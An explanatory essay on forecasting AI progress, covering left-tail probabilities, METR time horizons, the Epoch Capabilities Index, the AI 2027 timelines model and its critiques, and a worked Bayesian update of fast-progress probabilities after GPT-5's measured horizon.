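# The left tail of AI progress forecasts, and how a model release can make very fast near-term progress less likely

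## What the left tail of an AI forecast is, and how progress is measured

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters choose different levels, but a common one is the full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do all AI research and development without humans. Nobody knows when that will happen, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years instead of giving a single date. The left tail is the probability on the earliest dates, which are on the left of a chart with time on the horizontal axis.

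Those dates require extremely fast progress, and each new model from a leading AI company is evidence of how fast progress currently is. A single release can therefore halve or double the probability in the left tail while hardly moving the middle of the forecast. This can happen partly because of the shape of these distributions and partly because of how forecasters measure the speed of progress.

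### Medians, percentiles and tails

People usually quote a forecast's median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Other percentiles work the same way, so the 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster gives arrival a 10% chance. A forecaster can also choose a date and give the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then, such as "15% by the end of 2028". This is called a cumulative probability, and it is the most convenient way to describe the left tail.

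In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the example of a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Kokotajlo forecasts when an AI system will match top human experts at practically every cognitive task. He considers 2028 the single most likely year, but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His 10th percentile is 2027, his median is 2030, and his 90th percentile is after 2050. The median alone doesn't show that the early side of the forecast, from the 10th percentile to the median, spans about three years, while the late side, from the median to the 90th percentile, spans more than twenty.

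An early arrival date means fast progress, so the left tail of arrival dates is the right tail of progress speed. Taken literally, "left tail of progress speed" refers to scenarios in which AI progresses slowly, which is the opposite of what someone worried about early arrival means.

Arrival dates skew far to the right partly because arrival time is the remaining distance divided by speed. Suppose 12 units of progress remain and the pace might be 2, 4 or 6 units a year. The speeds are symmetric around 4, but the arrival times are six, three and two years. Compared with the middle pace, the slow pace delays arrival by three years, while the fast pace brings it forward by only one.

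Delays also add up. Full automation of AI research takes several steps, and any of them can stall for a long time, while none can take less than zero time. As an exaggerated example, suppose two steps must happen in sequence, and each independently takes one year with probability 60% and five years with probability 40%. The median for each step is one year, so the medians sum to two years. But both steps are quick only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the median total is six years, with one quick step and one slow one. The median of a sum of right-skewed delays usually exceeds the sum of their medians.

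In an appendix to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at that AI safety organisation, applies the rule to his own forecast of two milestones. The first is the point at which an AI company would do better to dismiss all its human AI researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020, and the second is AI that outperforms top human experts across the board. His median dates for the two are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them is only about 1.75 years. He notes that skewness explains only part of this difference. The 1.75 years also assumes that the first milestone arrives before 2035, and he expects the second to follow more quickly if the first arrives early.

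That correlation strongly affects the left tail, because an early date requires every step to go quickly. If four steps like the ones above are independent, and each has a 60% chance of being quick, the chance that all four are quick is 0.6 to the fourth power, or 13%. If a common cause, such as the general pace of research, speeds up or slows down all four together, the chance can be as high as 60%. Evidence about the general pace therefore has an unusually large effect on the estimated chance of an early date.

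Two invented forecasts show how the tail and the median can vary independently. Each row gives one forecaster's probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of the year named.

| | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2033 | 2036 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a model release | 20% | 35% | 50% | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| After it | 10% | 27% | 44% | 50% | 62% | 82% |

The forecaster has moved ten points of probability from the years up to 2028 to the five later intervals, two points to each. This halves the left tail and moves the median from the end of 2032 to the end of 2033. Only the six points moved past 2032 affect the median, and the new forecast has six points in 2033, so the median moves by one year. If the forecaster had put all ten points into 2029 to 2032, the median would not have moved.

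Real tails are much less tidy than this because forecasters have so little evidence about them. *AI Timelines*, a 2023 comparison, included three forecasts of when 99% of fully remote jobs would be automated. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Ajeya Cotra's 13 and Ege Erdil's 40. The comparison included a warning that the curves were very rough and not robust in either tail. A forecaster who goes from 12% to 8% may be responding to evidence, or their estimate may just vary from day to day.

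### The time horizon

To judge whether AI progress is following the fast scenarios, forecasters need a measure of ability that remains meaningful from year to year. Ordinary benchmarks work badly for this because they are fixed sets of test problems, and models soon solve nearly all of them. In March 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, proposed an alternative called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take to do it, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

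The researchers assembled 170 tasks, ranging from single steps that take a developer about a second to tasks that take up to 30 hours. One in the middle, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation, takes nine minutes. They timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail.

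For each model the researchers then fitted a curve of success against task length:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, and *h* and *β* are the two parameters fitted for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and the fall is rather gentle. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a factor of five corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86 (with natural logarithms). A model with that slope still succeeds a little over a third of the time on tasks twice as long as its horizon, and a little under two thirds of the time on tasks half as long as its horizon.

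Because the curve has only two parameters, the 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% horizon. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that getting better at very long tasks therefore flattens a model's whole fitted curve, which can even lower its 80% horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings of the measure. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works; AI agents typically finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on any one task can be very different. GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the task, such as freelancers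 or new hires. Familiarity with the work makes a large difference. When Kwa and colleagues tried out tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who regularly maintained it.

METR has since enlarged the suite to about 230 tasks in some 80 families, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, and has marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

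### Doubling times, and how fast is fast enough

Kwa and colleagues plotted the time horizons of 12 frontier models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. The points lay close to a straight line, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. A straight line on that scale means that the frontier time horizon doubles in a constant amount of calendar time, called the doubling time. They estimated it at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

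The horizon of any one model is much less certain than that. But the errors are correlated. If the suite's tasks happen to be easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, while the slope of the line stays about the same. METR is therefore more confident in the slope than in any single value. This helps in judging the left tail, because whether early dates are within reach depends on the slope. Some patience is also warranted when a new model is released, since it adds only one data point.

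A forecaster can turn an early date into a required speed with one line of arithmetic:

$$\text{required doubling time} = \frac{\text{days available}}{\log_2(\text{target horizon} / \text{current horizon})}$$

Suppose the best current model has a horizon of 5 hours, and the forecaster thinks some milestone needs 160 hours, about a working month. That is 32 times longer, or five doublings. To reach the milestone by an early date 600 days away, the horizon must double every 120 days on average. Suppose it actually doubles every 200 days. After 200 days, a new model has a horizon of 10 hours, which is on trend. Four doublings remain and 400 days are left, so the horizon must now double every 100 days on average. The early date has become harder to meet even though progress has not slowed.

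The answer is only an average, though. Under superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, the five doublings might take 160, 140, 120, 100 and 80 days, which also total 600. Someone who saw only the first doubling would think the pace was well below what was needed and might rule out the date too soon. METR found that an exponential curve fitted data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. That is a fair reason to assume exponential growth by default, but it is weaker evidence about the future, since growth might become superexponential only once AI systems do much of the research themselves.

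The target horizon of 160 hours is also a guess. METR notes that converting a time horizon into a research speed-up would require knowing how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing the rest by hand. So a serious forecaster gives the target a distribution, which further widens the spread of dates.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon depends on one organisation's tasks, most of them in software. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the idea. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

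$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where *C* is the capability of the model, *D* the difficulty of the benchmark and *α* the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Two models need not have taken the same test, so long as other models link their tests together, and so the scale can run on after individual benchmarks have become too easy.

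A benchmark's slope determines how well it distinguishes models of similar capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. As ECI rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale is linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, and a steeper line on the chart means faster progress. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. They also estimated that the frontier was rising by 0.55 of their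 original, unscaled units a year. By their conversion, this multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 a year and doubles it in about four months, though elsewhere in the paper they say five. METR's figure for 2019 to 2025 was nearly seven months, so a quoted doubling time should come with the measure and years it is based on.

The index has weaknesses. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results come in, so old scores shift a little. Developers can tune a model for well-known benchmarks or publish only flattering results, which Epoch AI tries to offset by running its own tests. A single score also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. This matters for the left tail because a release with a modest overall score could still bring the automation of AI research closer if it were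 especially good at coding.

### Why the tail matters apart from the median

Greenblatt argues in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that moderate differences between timelines matter little for what to do. For example, a median of 15 years instead of 6 would not change very much. But raising the chance of full automation of AI research within three years from 20% to 50% could change strategy substantially. He would mostly leave disagreements about dates alone, and argue hard only when very short timelines look quite likely, for instance when the chance is above 25% within two years.

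The idea is easiest to see in the case of a government that has to prepare. With 6 or 15 years, it can train specialists and pass laws. With 3 years, it must rely largely on the people and laws it already has. But the claim is too strong if it covers every decision. Some projects, such as research into raising human intelligence by genetic means, take decades to produce results, and their funders have good reason to care whether the chance of human-level AI within 20 years is 40% or 90%.

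Ord also dislikes single-number forecasts, but he concludes that everyone's distribution should be about as broad as his own. For transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, his median is 2038 and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He argues that well-informed people disagree widely, so anyone with a narrow range would have to assume that almost none of them has better foresight. Many of those people also have broad distributions. Kokotajlo, who is publicly known for short timelines, gives 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later.

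For Ord, this means that an official shouldn't simply pick the date he likes best from the credible range, just as a mayor shouldn't ignore a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. It also means that nobody can wait for the uncertainty to clear up, since it probably won't until the events have arrived. In an interview recorded on 2 July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he told Rob Wiblin that his median was 2038 but that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

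Slow projects can also be worthwhile under a broad distribution. Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years from plan to influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, even after accounting for the chance of early AI.

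Ord thinks governments, civil society and academics do too little to hedge against AI arriving early. He thinks the professionals who already work on making the AI transition go well hedge strongly, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date, though he admits that the full portfolio of work is hard to know. Some readers disagreed in replies under the essay. One held that most of these professionals should still concentrate on short timelines, because those scenarios are riskier, planning is easier for a world that has changed less, and work aimed at early arrival carries over to late arrival better than the reverse. Another thought the field was badly hedged because so little of its effort goes into buying time. Nobody in the exchange had a count of who works on what, so these judgments about hedging rest on impressions.

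How a shrinking left tail should affect a plan depends on when the plan would be useful. If the chance of transformative AI within five years fell from 20% to 10%, the expected value of Ord's book would rise from 80% to 90% of its full value, a gain of one eighth. An emergency plan that is useful only if transformative AI arrives within those five years would lose half its expected value.

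## Why very fast progress looked plausible in early 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long chain of text before answering. It was a big jump, and forecasters had little to compare it with, because METR did not publish its time-horizon trend until March 2025. In a reply under Greenblatt's *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025* (2025), one forecaster recalled giving artificial general intelligence (AGI) a double-digit percentage chance of arriving in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, when there were "some scary big jumps like o3 to digest" and no trends to extrapolate. Those chances add up to at least 27% over the three years. The forecaster did not define AGI, which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.

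Greenblatt held a milder version of this view. He wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had thought atypically fast progress in 2025 "pretty plausible".

### Untapped gains in training

By July 2025 Greenblatt was starting to doubt the fast case, but he listed three arguments for it that had seemed reasonably compelling to him around the time of the o3 announcement. All three concern how companies train their models. In pretraining, a model picks up most of its general knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. RL is easiest when a program can do the grading, for example by running tests on code.

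One argument was that companies still used little compute for RL, so for a while they could increase it much faster than total training compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RL takes 1% of a model's training compute and pretraining takes 99%. Multiplying RL by ten adds only 9% to the total, and multiplying it by a hundred roughly doubles the total. After that, RL uses about as much compute as pretraining, and further growth requires more chips. Greenblatt argued that the extra RL would bring fast progress only if companies could apply it directly to useful work, or if practice on something like competition programming carried over to useful work.

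He also thought OpenAI might not have tried very hard at agentic software engineering, in which a model works through many steps, editing files, running code and reacting to errors. OpenAI might have concentrated on single-turn RL, where the model gives one answer to one question. If so, the first company to train seriously on multi-step work might see rapid gains.

The remaining argument was that larger pretraining runs might still help a good deal. Earlier ones might have disappointed for somewhat random reasons, and with improved algorithms, some of the large runs of 2025 might succeed.

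Very fast progress in 2025 required only one of these to work out. If each had a 15% chance (again an invented number) and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 39%. If the gains existed, they should also have appeared in the models of 2025, because a company that can get large gains cheaply will usually do so within a year.

### How the AI 2027 model produced early dates

A forecast can also put a lot of probability on early dates because of how it is built. The best-documented case is the timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers,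 using 5% of its compute. The definition leaves out deciding which experiments are worth running, so this milestone falls short of the full automation of AI research.

The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and uses a doubling time of 4.5 months as of March 2025, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. The 4.5 months was a compromise, because METR's horizons had doubled every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since 2024, and the doubling time was only 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes.

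The two forecasters disagreed widely about how long the horizon had to become. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of working time, while Lifland's was 10 years because he thought a 6-month horizon on real work would correspond to a much longer one on METR's tasks. They mostly agreed about the shape of the curve. Jurkovic gave a 40% chance to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and Lifland gave it 45%. They gave most of the rest to ordinary exponential growth, and 10% to growth that slows down.

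That 10% has a large effect. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that 3.65, and the time needed for *n* doublings is

$$T_n = 4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 4.5 \cdot \frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{1-0.9} = 45\,(1-0.9^{\,n}) \text{ months}$$

As *n* grows, 0.9 to the power *n* shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. On this curve, the horizon passes every finite length, whether a month or a million years, before the end of 2028.

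| Target 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (250 hours) | 10 | 45 months (December 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |
| 10 years of work (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months (April 2031) | 37 months (April 2028) |
| Infinite | no finite number | never | 45 months (December 2028) |

Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This delays arrival by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by less than 8 months if it shrinks. This helps explain why both got a median of 2027 from this method despite their disagreement.

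The table covers only the growth of the horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic added about 4 months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about 1 month because companies have better models internally than they have released. They also assumed that AI would speed up AI research. In their simulation, algorithmic progress starts slightly above its 2024 pace and reaches 5.5 times that pace (Jurkovic) or 8.5 times (Lifland) by the time the superhuman coder arrives. Overall progress speeds up by less, because only about half of it comes from algorithms and the rest comes from compute. But the speedup still shortens the horizon's doublings in calendar time, even in the simulations labelled "exponential".

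Lifland put more weight on their other method, "benchmarks-and-gaps". It starts from the date when AI roughly matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, then adds time for each remaining difficulty, such as handling very large codebases or working without automatic feedback. The method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for three professional forecasters from FutureSearch.

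A critic in *comments on ai 2027* objected that this kind of forecast has a poor record, because people are bad at guessing what a task requires and keep finding new gaps after AI closes the old ones. One respondent conceded that people had made this mistake about chess, but argued that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal. The objection matters most for the early dates, because each gap the forecasters missed adds time.

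Lifland's overall forecast, which also allowed for factors outside the two models, had a median of 2030.

### Did the early dates come from the data?

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing that its early dates came much more from the assumed curve than from evidence. Lifland and his colleagues published a full reply that December, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

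The most striking of titotal's points was that the starting horizon does not affect the 45-month limit, which is the first doubling time divided by the shrinkage (4.5 / 0.1). If the best AI in March 2025 had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would be 36 doublings further back. Yet with the other inputs unchanged, it would reach Jurkovic's target only 15 months later, still before the end of 2028.

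Lifland and his colleagues replied that the starting horizon shouldn't be changed by itself. They argued that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so a much weaker AI should also start with a much longer doubling time. This is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond example, but the 10% matters just as much as before, and the original model treated it as certain. With a shrinkage of 8%, which Lifland later preferred, the limit moves from 45 months to 56.

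Horizons had grown faster since 2024, which suggested that doubling times might be shrinking. But titotal thought this was probably a blip or a switch to a new constant rate, and Lifland and his colleagues agreed that the speed-up was weak evidence. They relied on two conceptual arguments, and by December they thought superexponential growth deserved a probability above the 45% Lifland had given it.

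One of these arguments, which Kwa and colleagues had also made, is that task lengths are measured in human working time, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI will ever exist, growth has to become superexponential at some point. The other argument is that later doublings should come more easily because the skills they require help with many different long tasks. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more skill at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes.

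Both arguments are fairly convincing about very long horizons, but a 2027 date requires the time per doubling to start shrinking almost at once, from a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland's intuition was that the effect would become substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. He had also estimated the difficulty of various doublings without looking at what his estimates implied for the model. They implied that doublings would shrink by about 7% each between hours and weeks, and by about 30% each between weeks and years. He concluded that his curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones.

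Suppose doubling times start to shrink later than in the table above, staying at 4.5 months until the horizon reaches 32 hours and then falling by 10% with each doubling. The horizon then reaches Jurkovic's target after about 42 months instead of 29, which is hardly sooner than if doubling times never shrank. It reaches Lifland's target after 57 months instead of 37. So even if growth eventually becomes superexponential, a late start removes most of the chance of a superhuman coder in 2027.

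Another of titotal's criticisms was that the model reproduced past horizons poorly when run backwards. Much of this was due to a bug in how the code handled the research speed-up. At the halfway point, with a starting multiplier of 1.1 and a final one of 8.5, algorithmic progress should have been 1.87 times as fast as in 2024, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Fixing the bug moved the median about 9 months later. It also made the superexponential curve match the past much better and the exponential curve match it worse. Lifland and his colleagues said the good match was luck, since they hadn't tested it before publishing.

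Peter Johnson, another critic, had prompted further changes in May 2025. The largest was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research effort, which moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model by 13 months. Lifland also made superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones, which added 5 months.

Together, the corrections moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. This removed nearly half of the left tail without any news about AI. Lifland and his colleagues reasonably stressed that 30% is still high. But a forecaster who had accepted the 55% in April would have had to lower it more to account for the model's errors than most AI releases could justify.

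In titotal's view, people shouldn't base life decisions on models with so little empirical support. Lifland replied that people can't avoid betting on when AGI will arrive, since even deciding whether to go to law school involves such a bet. He thought a flawed model plus intuition was better than intuition alone. They agreed that many curves fit the past data, and both favoured plans that hold up under great uncertainty.

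The blogger Zvi writes in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events after publication. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the successor model, which put full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the April model had.

### The releases before GPT-5

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4 in May. Greenblatt found both somewhat below what the fast case had led him to expect. He inferred that there was probably no easy way to get massive gains from doing a lot of RL on agentic software engineering, or at least none that companies weren't already using. He also considered a narrower explanation, that Anthropic was worse at RL than OpenAI, since reasoning seemed to help OpenAI's models on this kind of work but not Anthropic's. Some Claude users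 disputed the claim about reasoning from experience, and the discussion settled on the weaker claim that it didn't help Anthropic's models much.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the data points behind the 3.5-month doubling time since 2024, which was faster than the historical trend. But the fast case required progress well above even that pace, so a model could support the faster trend and still be evidence against the most extreme scenarios.

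Seven months after announcing o3, OpenAI had released nothing substantially better at software engineering, although Greenblatt noted that o3 had been out for only three months. He had also come to think, partly from rumours, that OpenAI had trained o3 on software work more than he had assumed, and that the returns had not been very large. This weakened the argument that OpenAI could make big gains because it had neglected such training. He also had not seen improved pretraining produce a much better model.

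In July, xAI released Grok 4. The company seemed to have greatly scaled up its training, so the release looked like a direct test of whether more RL brings fast progress. A commenter put Grok 4's 50% horizon at 1.83 hours and o3's at 1.54 (the 110 minutes for o3 in the previous section is a different estimate). If horizons were doubling every four months, a frontier model released three months after o3 should have reached about 2.6 hours. Grok 4's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, shorter than o3's 20, partly because it failed some tasks that take people only a few seconds or minutes.

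Greenblatt put less weight on xAI's results than on the others. He thought it quite possible that xAI had done a bad job, for example by running inefficient RL on low-quality tasks, or that it had never really scaled RL up to the level of pretraining. xAI's weak results were therefore poor evidence of what a better-run attempt could achieve.

The same commenter saw a broader pattern of plateaus, and pointed out that the horizons of DeepSeek's models had risen only from 18 to 31 minutes between December 2024 and May 2025. But that is a doubling time of about six and a half months, close to METR's long-run trend. The commenter's other example is stronger evidence of a plateau. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, the horizon rose only from 5 to 9 minutes, a doubling time of more than 16 months.

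*AI 2027* had made predictions for mid-2025, and another comment compared them with the results. The scenario predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. By early August, the best OSWorld score was 60%. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4 scored about 68% with a minimal setup, and a more elaborate system had reached 75% in June. These scores were somewhat below the predictions, but not by enough to rule out the scenario.

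Some news pointed the other way. In July an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language. Commenters disagreed about how much this mattered. AI can get a long way in software engineering on tasks that a program can check, so a method for grading proofs might not help much there. But work that is hard to check may well be what holds back the automation of AI research, in which case progress on it would matter more than another few points on a coding benchmark.

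The forecaster who had once given AGI double-digit chances for each year now agreed with most of Greenblatt's post, and no longer thought that redirecting existing resources to RL on agentic software work was likely to be enough. But the forecaster did not drop the idea entirely, and compared it to chatbots. Someone in 2020 might have predicted that companies would soon turn language models into a mass consumer product. In mid-2022, a few months before such a product appeared, some smart people suspected that the technology had hit a wall.

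Fast progress could also have come from something new, such as models that go on learning while in use. The forecaster guessed that each year had about an 8% chance of a breakthrough leading to superhuman coders within a year or two. Another commenter thought companies would struggle to integrate such changes quickly, and put the chance at close to 0.3% a year for 2025 to 2027. Over three years these guesses come to 22% and 0.9%. The releases so far could do little to settle that disagreement, since they tested known methods. To judge those methods, Greenblatt was waiting for GPT-5, which he expected within weeks. OpenAI was rumoured to have focused it on agentic software engineering. His median guess for its time horizon was 2.75 hours, slightly below the fast trend.

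## How a single release should change the probability of fast progress

Greenblatt's guess of 2.75 hours was part of a test he set out in July 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5. If GPT-5 had a time horizon above 6 hours, software progress in 2025 would have been relatively fast, possibly very fast, and he would "naively expect this to continue". He thought a time horizon that long was plausible but unlikely. If the time horizon was below trend, he would see a pretty strong case against scaling up RL on agentic software engineering leading to faster progress in 2025 and 2026.

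### Where the 2.75 hours came from

Greenblatt started from o3's time horizon, which he took to be 1.5 hours. OpenAI had released o3 about four months before the date he expected for GPT-5, and time horizons had doubled about every four months in 2024 and 2025. That left time for one doubling:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} \times 2^{\,t/T} = 1.5 \times 2^{\,4/4} = 3 \text{ hours}$$

Here *t* is the time between the releases and *T* is the doubling time. He then rounded down to 2.75 hours because he thought GPT-5 was more likely to be below the trend than above it. The trend was already pretty fast, Claude Opus 4 had scored lower than expected, and some early reports suggested that GPT-5 would too. He also suspected that METR's tasks gave misleadingly low numbers at long horizons. The 6-hour mark is two doublings from o3, twice as much progress as the trend predicted.

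His original figures were 3.5 and 8 hours, because he mistakenly thought o3's horizon was 2 hours. So the prediction is quite sensitive to its starting point. Kwa and colleagues give 110 minutes for o3, and one doubling from there is 3 hours 40 minutes. They also found that o3 was well above the long-run trend. This may mean that the trend had become faster, but if o3 was partly a lucky high point, the next model would look disappointing beside it even if the trend hadn't changed. They had low confidence in the 2024–2025 trend because it rested on only seven frontier models.

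If the true doubling time was still the seven months of the long-run trend, GPT-5 should have had a horizon of about 2.2 hours, compared with 3 hours on the faster trend. These predictions are less than half a doubling apart, while the error bars on a single model have historically been about a factor of two in each direction (METR, 2026). One release four months after the last is therefore not enough to distinguish the two trends, but over a year their predictions would grow to 1.3 doublings apart.

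Greenblatt thought a below-trend result would be harder to recognise than one far above trend. He expected GPT-5 to be at least somewhat better than o3, so a disappointing horizon would probably be between 1.5 and 3 hours, while good results had no such upper limit. The difference between 2 and 3 hours is hard to measure. He also didn't want to rely on METR's number alone, so by "above 6 hours" he meant performance that looked like a 6-hour horizon across several relevant measures. One commenter translated his figure of 2.75 hours into a score of 78% to 80% on SWE-bench Verified, and guessed that GPT-5 would do slightly better.

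### Bayes' rule with three hypotheses

Greenblatt did not put probabilities on what he would conclude from each result. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do that. For two competing hypotheses *A* and *B* and an observation *E*,

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The left side is the odds of *A* against *B* after the observation. The first factor on the right is the odds before it, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under *A* divided by its probability under *B*. If the observation is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however impressive the observation is. With three or more hypotheses, the forecaster multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so they add up to 100%.

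The following numbers are invented to illustrate the method. The example uses Greenblatt's overall median of 2.75 hours as the median under the "trend" hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Median horizon expected for the release | Chance of full automation of AI research by 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25% | 6 hours | 60% |
| Trend | 55% | 2.75 hours | 12% |
| Slow | 20% | 1.75 hours | 3% |

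Before the release, the left tail is 0.25 × 60% + 0.55 × 12% + 0.20 × 3%, or about 22%. Fast contributes 15 of those 22 points, although it has only a quarter of the prior probability.

The forecaster also needs to decide how far a result might stray from the median. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to measure distances in doublings. The example uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.75 doublings, which puts about two thirds of results within a factor of 1.7 of the median. If METR's factor of two is a 95% interval, measurement error accounts for a standard deviation of about 0.5 doublings. The rest allows for uneven progress from one release to the next. The probability of a result under each hypothesis is then proportional to

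$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2 \times 0.75^2}\right), \qquad d = \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{measured horizon}}{\text{median under the hypothesis}}\right)$$

If the measured horizon is 2.28 hours, METR's figure for GPT-5, it is 1.40 doublings below the median for fast, 0.27 below the median for trend and 0.38 above the median for slow. The formula gives 0.177, 0.937 and 0.879. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.044, 0.515 and 0.176, which add up to 0.735. Dividing each product by that total gives 6% for fast, 70% for trend and 24% for slow. The left tail is now 0.06 × 60% + 0.70 × 12% + 0.24 × 3%, or about 13%.

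The probability of trend has risen by 15 points, even though the result was below trend's median, because the result was much less probable under fast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. The result is 5.3 times as probable under trend as under fast, but only 1.07 times as probable under trend as under slow. So a forecaster has learned a lot about whether progress is very fast, but almost nothing about whether it is on trend or slower.

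The same calculation for other results shows how the left tail responds. The last column repeats it with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings.

| Measured horizon | Fast | Trend | Slow | Left tail | Left tail with twice the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 hours | 3% | 64% | 34% | 10% | 17% |
| 2.28 hours | 6% | 70% | 24% | 13% | 19% |
| 2.75 hours | 11% | 72% | 18% | 15% | 20% |
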